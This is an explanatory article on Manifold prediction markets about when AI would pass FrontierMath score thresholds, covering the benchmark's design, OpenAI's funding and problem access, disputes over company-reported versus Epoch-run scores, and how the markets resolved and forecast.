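# Manifold markets on when AI would reach FrontierMath score thresholds

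## The benchmark and how the markets work

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, released it in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. At the time, the best AI systems solved under 2% of the problems. Within weeks, users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, were trading on whether an AI would score above 85%. Other markets used thresholds of 30% or 80%, or had users bet on the best score by a given date. The meaning of each bet depends on the problems, who runs the test, and who decides the market's outcome, usually the person who opened the market.

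### The problems

Epoch AI worked on the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who have written International Mathematical Olympiad questions (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). A problem typically takes a specialist hours, and some take days. One published sample concerns Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, and another requires finding a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. The Fields medallist Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging". He thought the only way to solve them in the near term without a true expert in the area would be for someone with partial knowledge, perhaps a graduate student from a neighbouring field, to work with an AI and a good deal of algebra software.

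Every FrontierMath problem has one definite answer, which may be a large whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. A script compares the submitted answer with the stored one, so nobody has to read a proof. Reviewers looked for problems where the chance of guessing the correct answer without doing the mathematics is below 1%. But because the script does not check the reasoning, a correct hunch backed by a computer search earns the same credit as a full derivation.

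The original benchmark has about 300 problems in three tiers, and most of the markets refer only to those tiers. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. In the November 2024 version, they made up about 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems. By the February 2025 version, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%, according to Epoch AI's account of a human contest on the benchmark, so the test became nominally harder after the first markets had opened. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a separate set of 50 research-level problems.

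For the launch, Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All could write and run code and had ample time to think. None scored above 2%, though top models at the time scored over 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older mathematics benchmarks.

The human contest gives some idea of how high the markets' thresholds are. In 2025 Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to MIT, where they worked in eight teams on 23 problems for four and a half hours with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, solved 22%. Because 70% of the contest problems came from Tier 3, Epoch AI reweighted the results to fit the whole benchmark, which gave about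 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams together. Epoch AI had doubts about this adjustment because it gave o4-mini about 37%, while the model had scored 19% in a full run. The humans would probably also have scored higher with more time. Even so, 85% is far above the roughly 30% that a good team might score in an afternoon.

Some of the stored answers were also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A trader on one of the 85% markets worked out that if 5% of the problems are faulty and earn no credit, an AI needs to solve 0.85 / 0.95, or nearly 90%, of the sound ones. Epoch AI's corrections of June 2026 showed that the error rate was much higher.

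### How Epoch AI tests a model

Before those corrections, Epoch AI had published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and kept the other 290 private to lower the risk that models would be trained on them. Its scores are based on the private problems, so a model needs 88 correct answers to exceed 30% and 247 to exceed 85%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the procedure for both problem sets. The model gets one problem and the type of answer it should return. It can reason at length and run Python code, in calls of up to 30 seconds, with the usual libraries for algebra and number theory. It then submits a short Python function named answer() that takes no input and returns the solution. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. Each attempt has a budget of one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model has to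 submit its answer after 660,000. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold to this level in November 2025 because models kept running out.

The same model can get very different scores under different set-ups. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and repeated attempts. In tests where a model works as an agent, the scaffold matters more than any other part of the set-up, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

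*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents, many of which run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents try several approaches at once, search the literature and review one another's drafts, with up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. Epoch AI entered the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems itself, so that the developers could not see them, and the system solved 23 of the 48 private ones, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19%. The gain presumably comes partly from better organisation and partly from more computing, but the two effects cannot be separated by comparing these scores.

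Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that in October 2025 the best result Epoch AI had seen from a single run was 29%, but models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all runs. Pass@k scoring counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. It overstates the ability of a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and some of the markets exclude it.

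Scores are also noisy. Epoch AI gives a standard error of two to three percentage points for a run on the 290 private problems and about six points for a Tier 4 score near 20%. Technical faults can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, most of which would then have counted as wrong, and the model scored 2%.

AI developers also run the benchmark themselves and announce their scores, which can differ from Epoch AI's scores for the same models. When its results disagreed with OpenAI's, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing, or that the scores might differ because OpenAI tested on a different set of problems, 180 from the November 2024 version. Anyone betting on a threshold needed to know which kind of score would count.

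### How a Manifold market works

Anyone can open a market on Manifold. New users start with Ṁ1,000 of mana, the site's play money, which they cannot exchange for cash. They use it to buy shares in an outcome, and each share in the correct outcome pays Ṁ1 when the market resolves.

Suppose a yes-or-no market stands at 30%. A YES share costs Ṁ0.30, so Ṁ30 buys 100 of them, ignoring the small rise in price that the purchase causes. If the answer is YES, the trader receives Ṁ100, a profit of Ṁ70. If it is NO, the trader loses the Ṁ30. Someone who thinks the true chance is 40% expects to make 0.4 × 100 − 30 = Ṁ10. Someone who thinks it is 20% expects to lose Ṁ10, and would do better to buy NO shares at Ṁ0.70. Traders on both sides push the price towards their own estimates, which is why people read it as a probability. Traders can also sell before the market resolves. If the price climbs to 50%,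 the holder can sell the 100 shares for roughly Ṁ50.

Most small bets trade against an automated market maker, a formula that moves the price with every purchase. A trader with more mana can instead place a limit order, an offer to buy at a stated price that stays open until others accept it. On one of the 85% markets, somebody offered Ṁ25,000 for YES at 30%, enough for about 83,000 shares. While an order like that stands, sellers have to fill it completely before the price can drop below 30%. In a market with a few dozen participants, one person may then have a large influence on the displayed probability.

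Some markets have several answers. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* offered six score ranges, or buckets, from "0% - 35%" to "65 - 100%". Only one bucket could be right, so their prices should add up to about 100%. A trader who backed 50–65% would lose if the best score was 66%. Other markets have independent answers, each with its own yes-or-no price.

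A market's creator writes its terms and normally decides its resolution, the outcome that determines how traders are paid. Manifold lets creators use their own judgement, though its moderators can overturn a decision in exceptional cases. The terms of *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* are typical. The market resolves YES if credible reports before 1 January 2027 put the best average accuracy of any AI model above 85.0%. Blog posts are acceptable as reports. Training on the test problems counts as cheating, and the creator keeps discretion over what is valid.

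That left a lot open, and traders asked about it in the comments. The creator, who goes by Bayesian, answered that credible results count even if they use a different scaffold or more computing power than Epoch AI does, and that only the original benchmark matters, whatever Epoch AI might add later. Both answers were on the market's Manifold page in November 2025. The first makes YES considerably easier to reach, since a company-reported score from a large and expensive system would count. A trader who had read only the title could easily have assumed that such a score would not.

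### The questions

The Manifold markets fall into three groups. The first is about the 30% mark, mainly *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which accepted "any fully-automated computer method". In the second, traders bet on which range the best score by the end of 2025 would fall into. The third covers 80% and 85% by later dates. It includes "over 85% before 2027", a version that closes a year later (*Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*), "over 80% before 2027", and *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, where traders bet on the year and only a first attempt at each problem counts.

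Matthew Barnett created the 2028 market, and Bayesian adapted the 2027 one from it. The reference list of *AI co-mathematician* includes an M. Barnett among the FrontierMath paper's authors. This is apparently the same person, which would make one of the benchmark's authors responsible for resolving a market on it.

### Prices before o3

Past prices for these markets come from stored copies of Manifold's pages, each of which records the price on one day. The copies don't show how prices moved in between, including how far a price jumped in the hours after an announcement, and for some markets the first copy comes months after trading began. A stored price can also be out of date. In May 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will Al achieve 85% or higher score*, a market with 11 traders, still gave 4% to "Jan 1, 2026", a date more than four months in the past. Small differences between prices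 in thinly traded markets therefore mean little.

The earliest available price is for "over 85% before 2027". According to Manifold, it was 31% on 30 November 2024, with 48 traders, and 29% on 16 December, with 49. The price had fallen below the level of the Ṁ25,000 order with only one new trader, so whoever placed that order had presumably withdrawn it by then.

Those two figures are the best evidence of what Manifold's traders believed before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. When the best score was under 2%, traders gave AI a nearly one-in-three chance of exceeding 85% within about two years. This forecast was bold, especially since traders already knew about the faulty problems, but it came from fewer than fifty people betting play money.

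No price from before o3 is available for "over 30% before 2026" or "over 85% before 2028". Any score that satisfied the 2027 market would also satisfy the 2028 one, so consistent traders would have priced the 2028 market at 29% or more.

Another market from those weeks, *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, asked about the leading system at the end of 2025. On 30 November 2024, it gave a 45% chance that the developer would be Google DeepMind, 43% that it would be OpenAI, and 34% that it would be a company from outside Britain and the United States. The answers were independent, so their prices did not have to sum to 100%, and these three total 122% even though they are almost mutually exclusive. Only five people had traded, so the prices may mean little, but they show no clear favourite among the developers. The traders also put 45% on the leader being a narrow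 system without general knowledge and 39% on it belonging to OpenAI's o1 family.

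## The 30% questions, o3 and OpenAI's funding

Two Manifold markets used a 30% threshold under very different terms. Bayesian's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* kept the terms of that user's 85% market, including the rule against training on the test problems, except that the threshold was 30.0%, the deadline was a year earlier and any fully automated method counted. A user called sponge opened the other, *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, and wrote no rules for it. Its description is a passage copied from Epoch AI's launch announcement, so traders had to guess whose scores would count and whether a model could have several attempts at each problem. Both markets were small, with 34 and 22 traders.

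### o3 and the prices around it

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, and reported that it scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against 2% for the best earlier model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, describes an exchange the day after the announcement with Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who was shocked by the score and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 30% threshold was less than five points away, with a year left to reach it.

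The stored copies of both 30% markets date from after they resolved, so their prices around the o3 announcement have to be estimated from other forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was below 24%, the score the survey's organisers credited to o3. A typical respondent therefore thought AI had a less than even chance of passing 30% in 2025. Manifold's traders may have been more optimistic, judging by their early prices for a score above 85%.

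The nearest price after o3 comes from an early version of the market on the best score of 2025. On 18 January 2025, about two weeks before anyone reported a score above 30%, its traders gave an 89% chance to a best score of 30% or more and 9% to one between 20% and 30%. Only 13 people had traded. The market also limited computing costs, which Bayesian's did not, so YES should, if anything, have been more likely in Bayesian's market.

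The clearest rise was in the market on "over 85% before 2027", which went from 29% on 16 December 2024 to 55% on 11 April 2025, according to Manifold. On the later date, "over 85% before 2028" stood at 72%. The o3 announcement must account for some of the rise, but OpenAI also released o3-mini in those four months, and the stored prices don't show how much each contributed.

### Who paid for the benchmark

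On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI updated the FrontierMath paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. The footnote did not mention money or access to the problems.

In mid-January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark did not know about OpenAI's role. The contractor wrote that most of them had believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the o3 launch, and that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. Besiroglu also confirmed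 that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on this material.

That did not satisfy the critics. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported for Fortune that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". A company with unlimited access to a test can benefit without training on it, by running the test on many experimental versions of a model and developing whichever scores best. An agreement not to train on the problems does not prevent this. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, which would rule out both training and this indirect use, but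 outsiders had no way to check.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

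The clarification weakened part of the apology. The contract had kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public, but not from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Besiroglu had also written as if a held-out problem set already existed, whereas Glazer described it as still in development. Epoch AI therefore had no finished set of unseen problems for checking o3's 25.2% score when OpenAI announced it.

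The dispute had no visible effect on the 30% markets. Neither page has a comment about the funding, and the 89% price dates from the days when the dispute broke out, too early to reflect it fully. Traders had a reason to care, though, because Bayesian's terms would have disqualified OpenAI's scores if it had trained on the problems.

A new, separate Manifold market, *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset*, addressed some of the doubt. It would resolve YES if o3 scored between 20% and 30% on the held-out problems, within five points of its original result. The market's probability was 72% on 23 February 2025 and 59% on 16 March, with 38 traders on both dates. No resolution is available.

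The first of those prices was probably too high even for someone who trusted OpenAI completely. If o3 really could solve a quarter of such problems and Epoch AI tested it on 50 of them, the binomial distribution gives it about a 67% chance of getting 10 to 15 right, which is a score between 20% and 30%. The market would also have resolved NO if OpenAI had refused the test or if o3 had scored above 30%, though a score that high would hardly suggest cheating.

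### How 32% settled both markets

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. OpenAI reported that with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in Tier 3. Bayesian's market resolved YES the same day. The only comment on its page is "o3-mini got 32%".

The other market took three weeks to resolve, and it resolved YES on 20 February. In the meantime, one trader pointed out the 32% and wrote that the market could now resolve, another asked sponge what the delay was, and somebody appealed to Manifold's moderators. One trader doubted the numbers because OpenAI listed the older o1-mini at 5.8% on a single attempt, while the FrontierMath paper had put every model it tested below 2%. The trader asked whether OpenAI had run the test in the same way as the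 paper.

They had not, and the difference was large. When Epoch AI ran its own test of o3-mini at high reasoning effort, the model scored 11%. The problem set for that run is dated 28 February 2025, so the result presumably came too late for either market's creator to consider.

The margin at 32% was also small. If OpenAI used the 180 problems of the November 2024 version, as Epoch AI suspected, 32% corresponds to about 58 correct answers, and 55 were enough to exceed 30%. The standard error for such a score is about 3.5 percentage points, or six problems, so a slightly different selection of problems could have left o3-mini below 30%. This made no difference to the markets, because Bayesian's terms referred to the reported score and sponge's market had no terms to the contrary.

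Judging by OpenAI's own figures, the harder problem set explains only a little of the gap between its 32% and Epoch AI's 11%. Tier 3 made up a quarter of the November version, so OpenAI's scores of 28% on Tier 3 and 32% overall imply about 33% on the two easier tiers. Tier 3 made up 40% of the February version, where the same success rates would give 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 33, or 31%. The harder mix therefore accounts for about one of the 21 points, unless the added problems were also harder than the old ones within each tier.

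Computing power is a better explanation for OpenAI's higher score. At the time, Epoch AI allowed a tenth of the tokens it has allowed since November 2025. Glazer had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run and described them as extremely long in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. By Glazer's account, o3-mini carried on a kind of internal dialogue, caught many of its own mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Glazer did not know exactly what OpenAI had done to get the higher score, but was fairly sure that the public could not get the same performance from the model.

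### Whose score should count

OpenAI likewise released o3 in April 2025 without a new FrontierMath score, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. TechCrunch noted, in a report reprinted by BusinessGhana, that this matched a lower score OpenAI had also published in December. The released model also differed somewhat from the one announced. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since optimised o3 for cost and general usefulness.

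This gap also decided Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* The market was to resolve to the highest score OpenAI claimed after the release, or by the creator's judgement if OpenAI published nothing within two weeks. In a copy of the page stored on 27 April 2025, which seems to show an earlier state, the probability of a score below 30% was only 3%. OpenAI published nothing. The creator disliked having to rely on Epoch AI's lower numbers but decided that "less than 30%" was fair, and the market resolved that way on 14 May.

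Later in 2025, two users argued about this in the comments on the market for that year's best score. A trader called bens asked why an earlier version of the market had already resolved above 30%, and why anyone would take a company's internal numbers seriously. The other user, Bayesian, defended the numbers.

Companies gain from high scores, bens argued, and have many ways to get them, such as reporting only the flattering benchmarks or testing repeatedly and keeping the best result. bens also argued that even if OpenAI was perfectly honest, benchmark scores are useful for comparing models, which requires testing them all under the same conditions. If a student takes the SAT with unlimited time and internet access, the score can't be compared with other students' scores. OpenAI's 32% was more than double what Epoch AI had measured for the same model, and OpenAI had not fully described its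 test conditions.

Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% was real. Running a test ten times and hiding the nine worst results would be statistical malpractice, Bayesian argued, but letting a system make dozens of attempts, compare them without seeing the answer key and then submit one answer is a legitimate use of computing power, more like letting a student think for five years. On this view, people should care about what the whole system can do, including its scaffold. Bayesian also argued, and bens never really answered, that if a company had trained its model on the private problems, the model would do better in Epoch AI's runs too, so preferring Epoch-run scores doesn't protect against that kind of cheating.

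Bayesian had the better case on the 30% markets. "Any fully-automated computer method" covers an expensive internal system, and Bayesian wrote that wording before anyone knew which side it would favour. sponge's market could have gone either way. On comparing developers, bens was right, and Bayesian more or less conceded this in November 2025. According to Manifold, Bayesian was unsure whether a market on the best model at FrontierMath should use Epoch AI's evaluation or the highest reported score, and proposed that somebody uninvolved should guess if the answer was unclear.

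If the two 30% markets had accepted only scores from Epoch AI's own runs, they would still have resolved YES before the end of 2025, but months later. On 17 October 2025, the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run was 29%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November, scored 38% in Epoch AI's own test.

### Did OpenAI's access inflate its scores?

Epoch AI's low score for o3 is, if anything, evidence that OpenAI had not cheated in December. OpenAI could see the solutions to most of the problems that Epoch AI used, and a model that has memorised answers needs little computing to repeat them, so a heavily contaminated o3 should have done well in Epoch AI's run too. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

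A better test compares the same model's scores, under the same set-up, on problems that OpenAI could see and problems that it could not. Tier 4 allows this because OpenAI has 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20 problems and their solutions. In January 2026 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, because its usual software kept timing out. The model solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%) and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%). In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI concludes that there was "no evidence of over-fitting".

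That conclusion is fair, but 48 problems are too few to support a much stronger one. If the two groups were equally hard and access made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of a split at least this uneven, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. Seeing problems in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at them, so the held-out problems are probably easier. This is consistent with GPT-5 Pro's earlier results in 2025, when it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. But the two models' results are not independent, because both faced the same problems.

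If the held-out problems are easier, comparing scores on the two sets could hide a real advantage from access. Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 3 of the 28 visible problems without access. Access would then have given it two more, but the comparison would still look reassuring. Running the same comparison on a model from a company that never saw the problems, such as Google, would help separate difficulty from access. Some of the problems were also faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organization corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7 in June 2026.

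The 30% markets concerned Tiers 1–3, where the evidence is less reassuring about contamination. OpenAI has all 290 private problems in those tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them against 25% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. For Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% interval runs from a 5-point advantage on the held-out problems to a 25-point advantage on the others. The data are compatible with no contamination, but also with enough to matter in a market decided by two percentage points. OpenAI published no such breakdown for the o3-mini run that settled both 30% markets.

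## The best score by the end of 2025

After AI passed 30% in January 2025, traders still had to guess how high the best score would get by December. The main Manifold market on this copied a question from the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey and would also determine the year's best score, which Manifold would use to pay its traders. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, was in charge of those decisions, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

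### Two versions of one market

The market's first version had a top bucket of 30–100%. That was reasonable while the best AI systems solved 2% of the problems, but by 18 January 2025 traders gave that bucket an 89% chance, and the market could not show whether they expected a score of 31% or 90%. By then Manifold had opened a second version with six buckets, most of them above 35%. Manifold preferred replacing markets to starting with twenty buckets, which would have spread the mana available for trading too thinly.

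The first version resolved early, after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini. The best score of a year can only rise, so one valid score above 30% was enough to decide it. But Bayesian told other traders that AI Digest might not have confirmed the 32%, and that Manifold would probably have to reverse the resolution if AI Digest rejected the score. The final result for the year was well above 30%, so the validity of the 32% did not affect the outcome.

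Both versions had the same rules. An AI system could use tools and any scaffold, but could not have an unfair advantage over human mathematicians. This ruled out pass@k, which allows several answers per problem, because a mathematician submits only one. Lifland was inclined to accept majority voting, in which a system works out many answers and submits the most common one. Only scores on the original benchmark, now Tiers 1–3, counted. AI Digest could adjust or disqualify scores inflated by training on the problems. The computing could not cost more than paying a human to achieve the same result.

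The ban on pass@k excluded some high scores. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 27% of the problems in a single attempt and 49% in at least one of 16 attempts. Traders and forecasters cited the 49% as a reason for optimism, including on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, where 293 people made forecasts and the answer was No. AI Digest would not have accepted the 49% score. It had already refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts.

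### What o3 was worth under the cost rule

The cost rule was harder to apply, because OpenAI had not said what it spent to get o3's 25.2% score. Eric Neyman, a trader, asked how the market would resolve if it closed at the end of 2024. He guessed 5–10%, based on the lower of two scores in OpenAI's chart, and Lifland replied with an estimate.

Lifland started from a remark by an Epoch AI employee suggesting that OpenAI had spent about as much on FrontierMath as on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. On ARC-AGI, o3 had cost about $20 per task in a cheap setting and $3,500 in an expensive one. FrontierMath problems are harder, so Lifland guessed that o3 needed $20 per problem to score 8% and $10,000 per problem to score 25%.

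Lifland also estimated how much it would cost per problem for humans to reach the same scores. A problem at the 8th percentile of difficulty might take a graduate student four hours and cost $200, while one at the 25th percentile might take three days and cost $1,000.

On these figures, o3 cost a tenth as much as a human at a score of 8% and ten times as much at 25%. If both costs rise in straight lines on a logarithmic scale, they are equal at a score of about 16%, halfway between the two, at roughly $450 per problem. Under the rule, o3's score would therefore have counted as 16%.

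Lifland soon revised this. The Epoch AI employee had probably been comparing total bills, which for ARC-AGI were about $2,000 and $350,000. Dividing those totals by FrontierMath's roughly 290 problems gives about $7 and $1,200 per problem. Lifland used these lower costs and dropped the allowance for harder problems. With these changes, o3 was only slightly more expensive than a human at 25%, and the lines crossed at about 24%. The survey listed 24% as o3's score and marked it as unconfirmed.

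The estimate was careful, but it rested on guesses about both sides' costs, and one misread remark had moved it by eight points, more than the width of three of the new market's six buckets. If OpenAI had announced a high score from a very expensive system in December 2025, traders would have relied on the same kind of estimate. Epoch AI's standard setup mostly avoids this difficulty because its token limit presumably keeps the cost per problem well below a mathematician's wages.

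### From optimism to caution

The first stored prices for the new buckets come from a sweepstakes edition, in which traders could win real money. Manifold was ending sweepstakes and settled this one at its current prices on 12 February 2025, when it had 14 traders. The main edition continued in mana and had 113 traders on 29 October, the date of its last available copy.

| Best score in 2025 | Sweepstakes edition, 12 February | Main edition, 29 October |
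|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

The optimism in February was understandable because the best reported score had risen from 2% to 25% to 32% in under two months. Traders were still optimistic in spring. By 16 April, 18 people had traded on the score OpenAI would report for o3 after releasing the model, and the market put the chance of a score below 30% at only 6%. Their prices imply a median of about 40%, which no model reached until December.

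Over the following months, progress was much slower than those prices implied. o3's best score in Epoch AI's tests was about 19%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% at medium reasoning effort, or 29% with ten times the usual token budget. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also scored 29%, a record at the time according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. By mid-October, no Epoch-run score had reached the 32% that OpenAI had reported in January, so a final score below 35% looked likely.

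There was also evidence for a higher score. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times, and the model solved 46% of them at least once, compared with 29% in a typical run. A new model could therefore pass 40% by reliably solving the problems that GPT-5 solved only in some runs. Traders discussed this report in October, but they mostly argued about its much higher figures for all models combined. Bayesian offered to bet Ṁ5,000 at 60% against one bucket, apparently the lowest, because of "a vague intuition" that OpenAI would release a model with a lot of computing power at the end of the year.

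That intuition was roughly right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November, even though Epoch AI marked 10 of the 290 problems as wrong because of connection errors. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on Tiers 1–3, with Python and maximum reasoning effort. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 31.0%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

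AI Digest's final figure was 40.7%, based on Epoch AI's evaluations. The model behind it was almost certainly GPT-5.2, because OpenAI reported 40.3% for that model and the Manifold market about the leading system at the end of 2025 resolved in favour of OpenAI and its numbered GPT series. The two scores probably differ by a single problem, since 40.7% corresponds to 118 correct answers out of 290 and 40.3% to 117. For o3-mini, the company-reported and Epoch-run scores had differed by 21 points.

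### Scoring the prices

Under the market's terms, a score of 40.7% makes 40–45% the winning bucket, although no copy of the page from after the resolution is available. Traders had given that bucket 12% in February and 9% in October. February's forecast was better by this measure, which doesn't account for how far the rest of the probability was from the actual score. A prediction of 39%, for example, would miss the bucket but be much closer than a prediction of 80%.

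The ranked probability score takes distance into account. At the top of each bucket, it compares the forecast probability that the result is no higher than that with the truth, which is 0 or 1. It then squares the gaps and adds them up, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and larger numbers are worse. In October, the cumulative probabilities were 0.57, 0.73, 0.82, 0.90, 0.95 and 1. The true values were 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The score is therefore

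0.57² + 0.73² + 0.18² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0² ≈ 0.90.

The February prices score about 1.03, or 1.05 after correcting for their total of 101%. Assigning an equal probability to each of the six buckets would have scored better, at 0.53.

That comparison favors the equal spread, because the buckets have very different widths. Putting one sixth on each bucket means giving a 50% chance to a score between 35% and 50%, a rather specific forecast that happened to be good. Someone who considered every score from 0% to 100% equally likely would have put 35% on the lowest bucket, 5% on each of the narrow ones, 15% on 50–65% and 35% on the highest. That forecast scores 0.96, which is between the scores for October and February.

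The result was also very close to a boundary. With three fewer correct answers, GPT-5.2 would have scored 39.7%, and the 35–40% bucket would have won. October's prices would then have scored 0.44, February's about 1.7 and the equal spread 0.86. Three problems is well below the standard error of a single run, which is about eight problems. Epoch AI had also raised its token budget tenfold on 13 November, two weeks after the October prices, and a similar increase had added four points to GPT-5's score.

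February's traders were far too optimistic. Interpolating within the buckets puts their median at about 56%, some 15 points too high. October's traders were somewhat too pessimistic, with a median below 35%, at least 6 points too low. The difference does not show that mana traders forecast better than people playing for cash, because the two groups differed in size and in what they could win, and October's traders had eight more months of results to go on.

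### Betting on 80%

Some traders expected far more than 40%. The user sponge, who had opened one of the 30% markets, also opened *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. It had 115 traders and, again, no rules. A trader asked whether official Epoch AI results or outside claims would count, but sponge never answered on the page. The market resolved NO on 1 January 2026.

No price from early 2025 is available, but the comments show what people were willing to pay around the time xAI released Grok 3 that February. Bayesian wanted to buy Ṁ5,000 of YES at 36%. Others placed orders for NO at 35% and 40%, including one for Ṁ10,000. Bayesian drew confidence from a market about a 90% threshold on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Bayesian thought 90% would be much harder to reach than 80% because about a tenth of the problems might be faulty. Timothy Johnson, who was betting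 on NO, called the Polymarket prices "free money".

One trader noticed that "over 80%" cost more on Manifold than the 65–100% bucket did in the AI Digest market. If the two markets accept the same scores, these prices are inconsistent, because every score above 80% is also above 65%. For example, if YES on "over 80%" costs Ṁ0.40 and a share of the 65–100% bucket costs Ṁ0.38, a trader can buy NO on "over 80%" for Ṁ0.60 and the bucket share, spending Ṁ0.98 in total. The NO share pays Ṁ1 if the best score is below 65%, the bucket share pays Ṁ1 if it is above 80%, and both pay if it is in between, so the trader makes at least Ṁ0.02 in every case.

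But the markets did not accept the same scores. If a system cost more than human wages, or had several attempts marked, sponge might have accepted its score while AI Digest rejected it, and the trader would have lost both bets. That risk could justify a small price difference, though traders probably hadn't thought it through. A sure profit of Ṁ0.02 is also a poor reason to tie up Ṁ0.98 for most of a year, so such an inconsistency can persist even when people notice it.

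The probability was lower in a market with stricter terms. Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* required a single run and a score that Epoch AI reported or acknowledged. It stood at 25% on 22 April 2025, with 25 traders. Epoch AI had already published its low score for o3 by then, so the stricter terms may explain only part of the difference.

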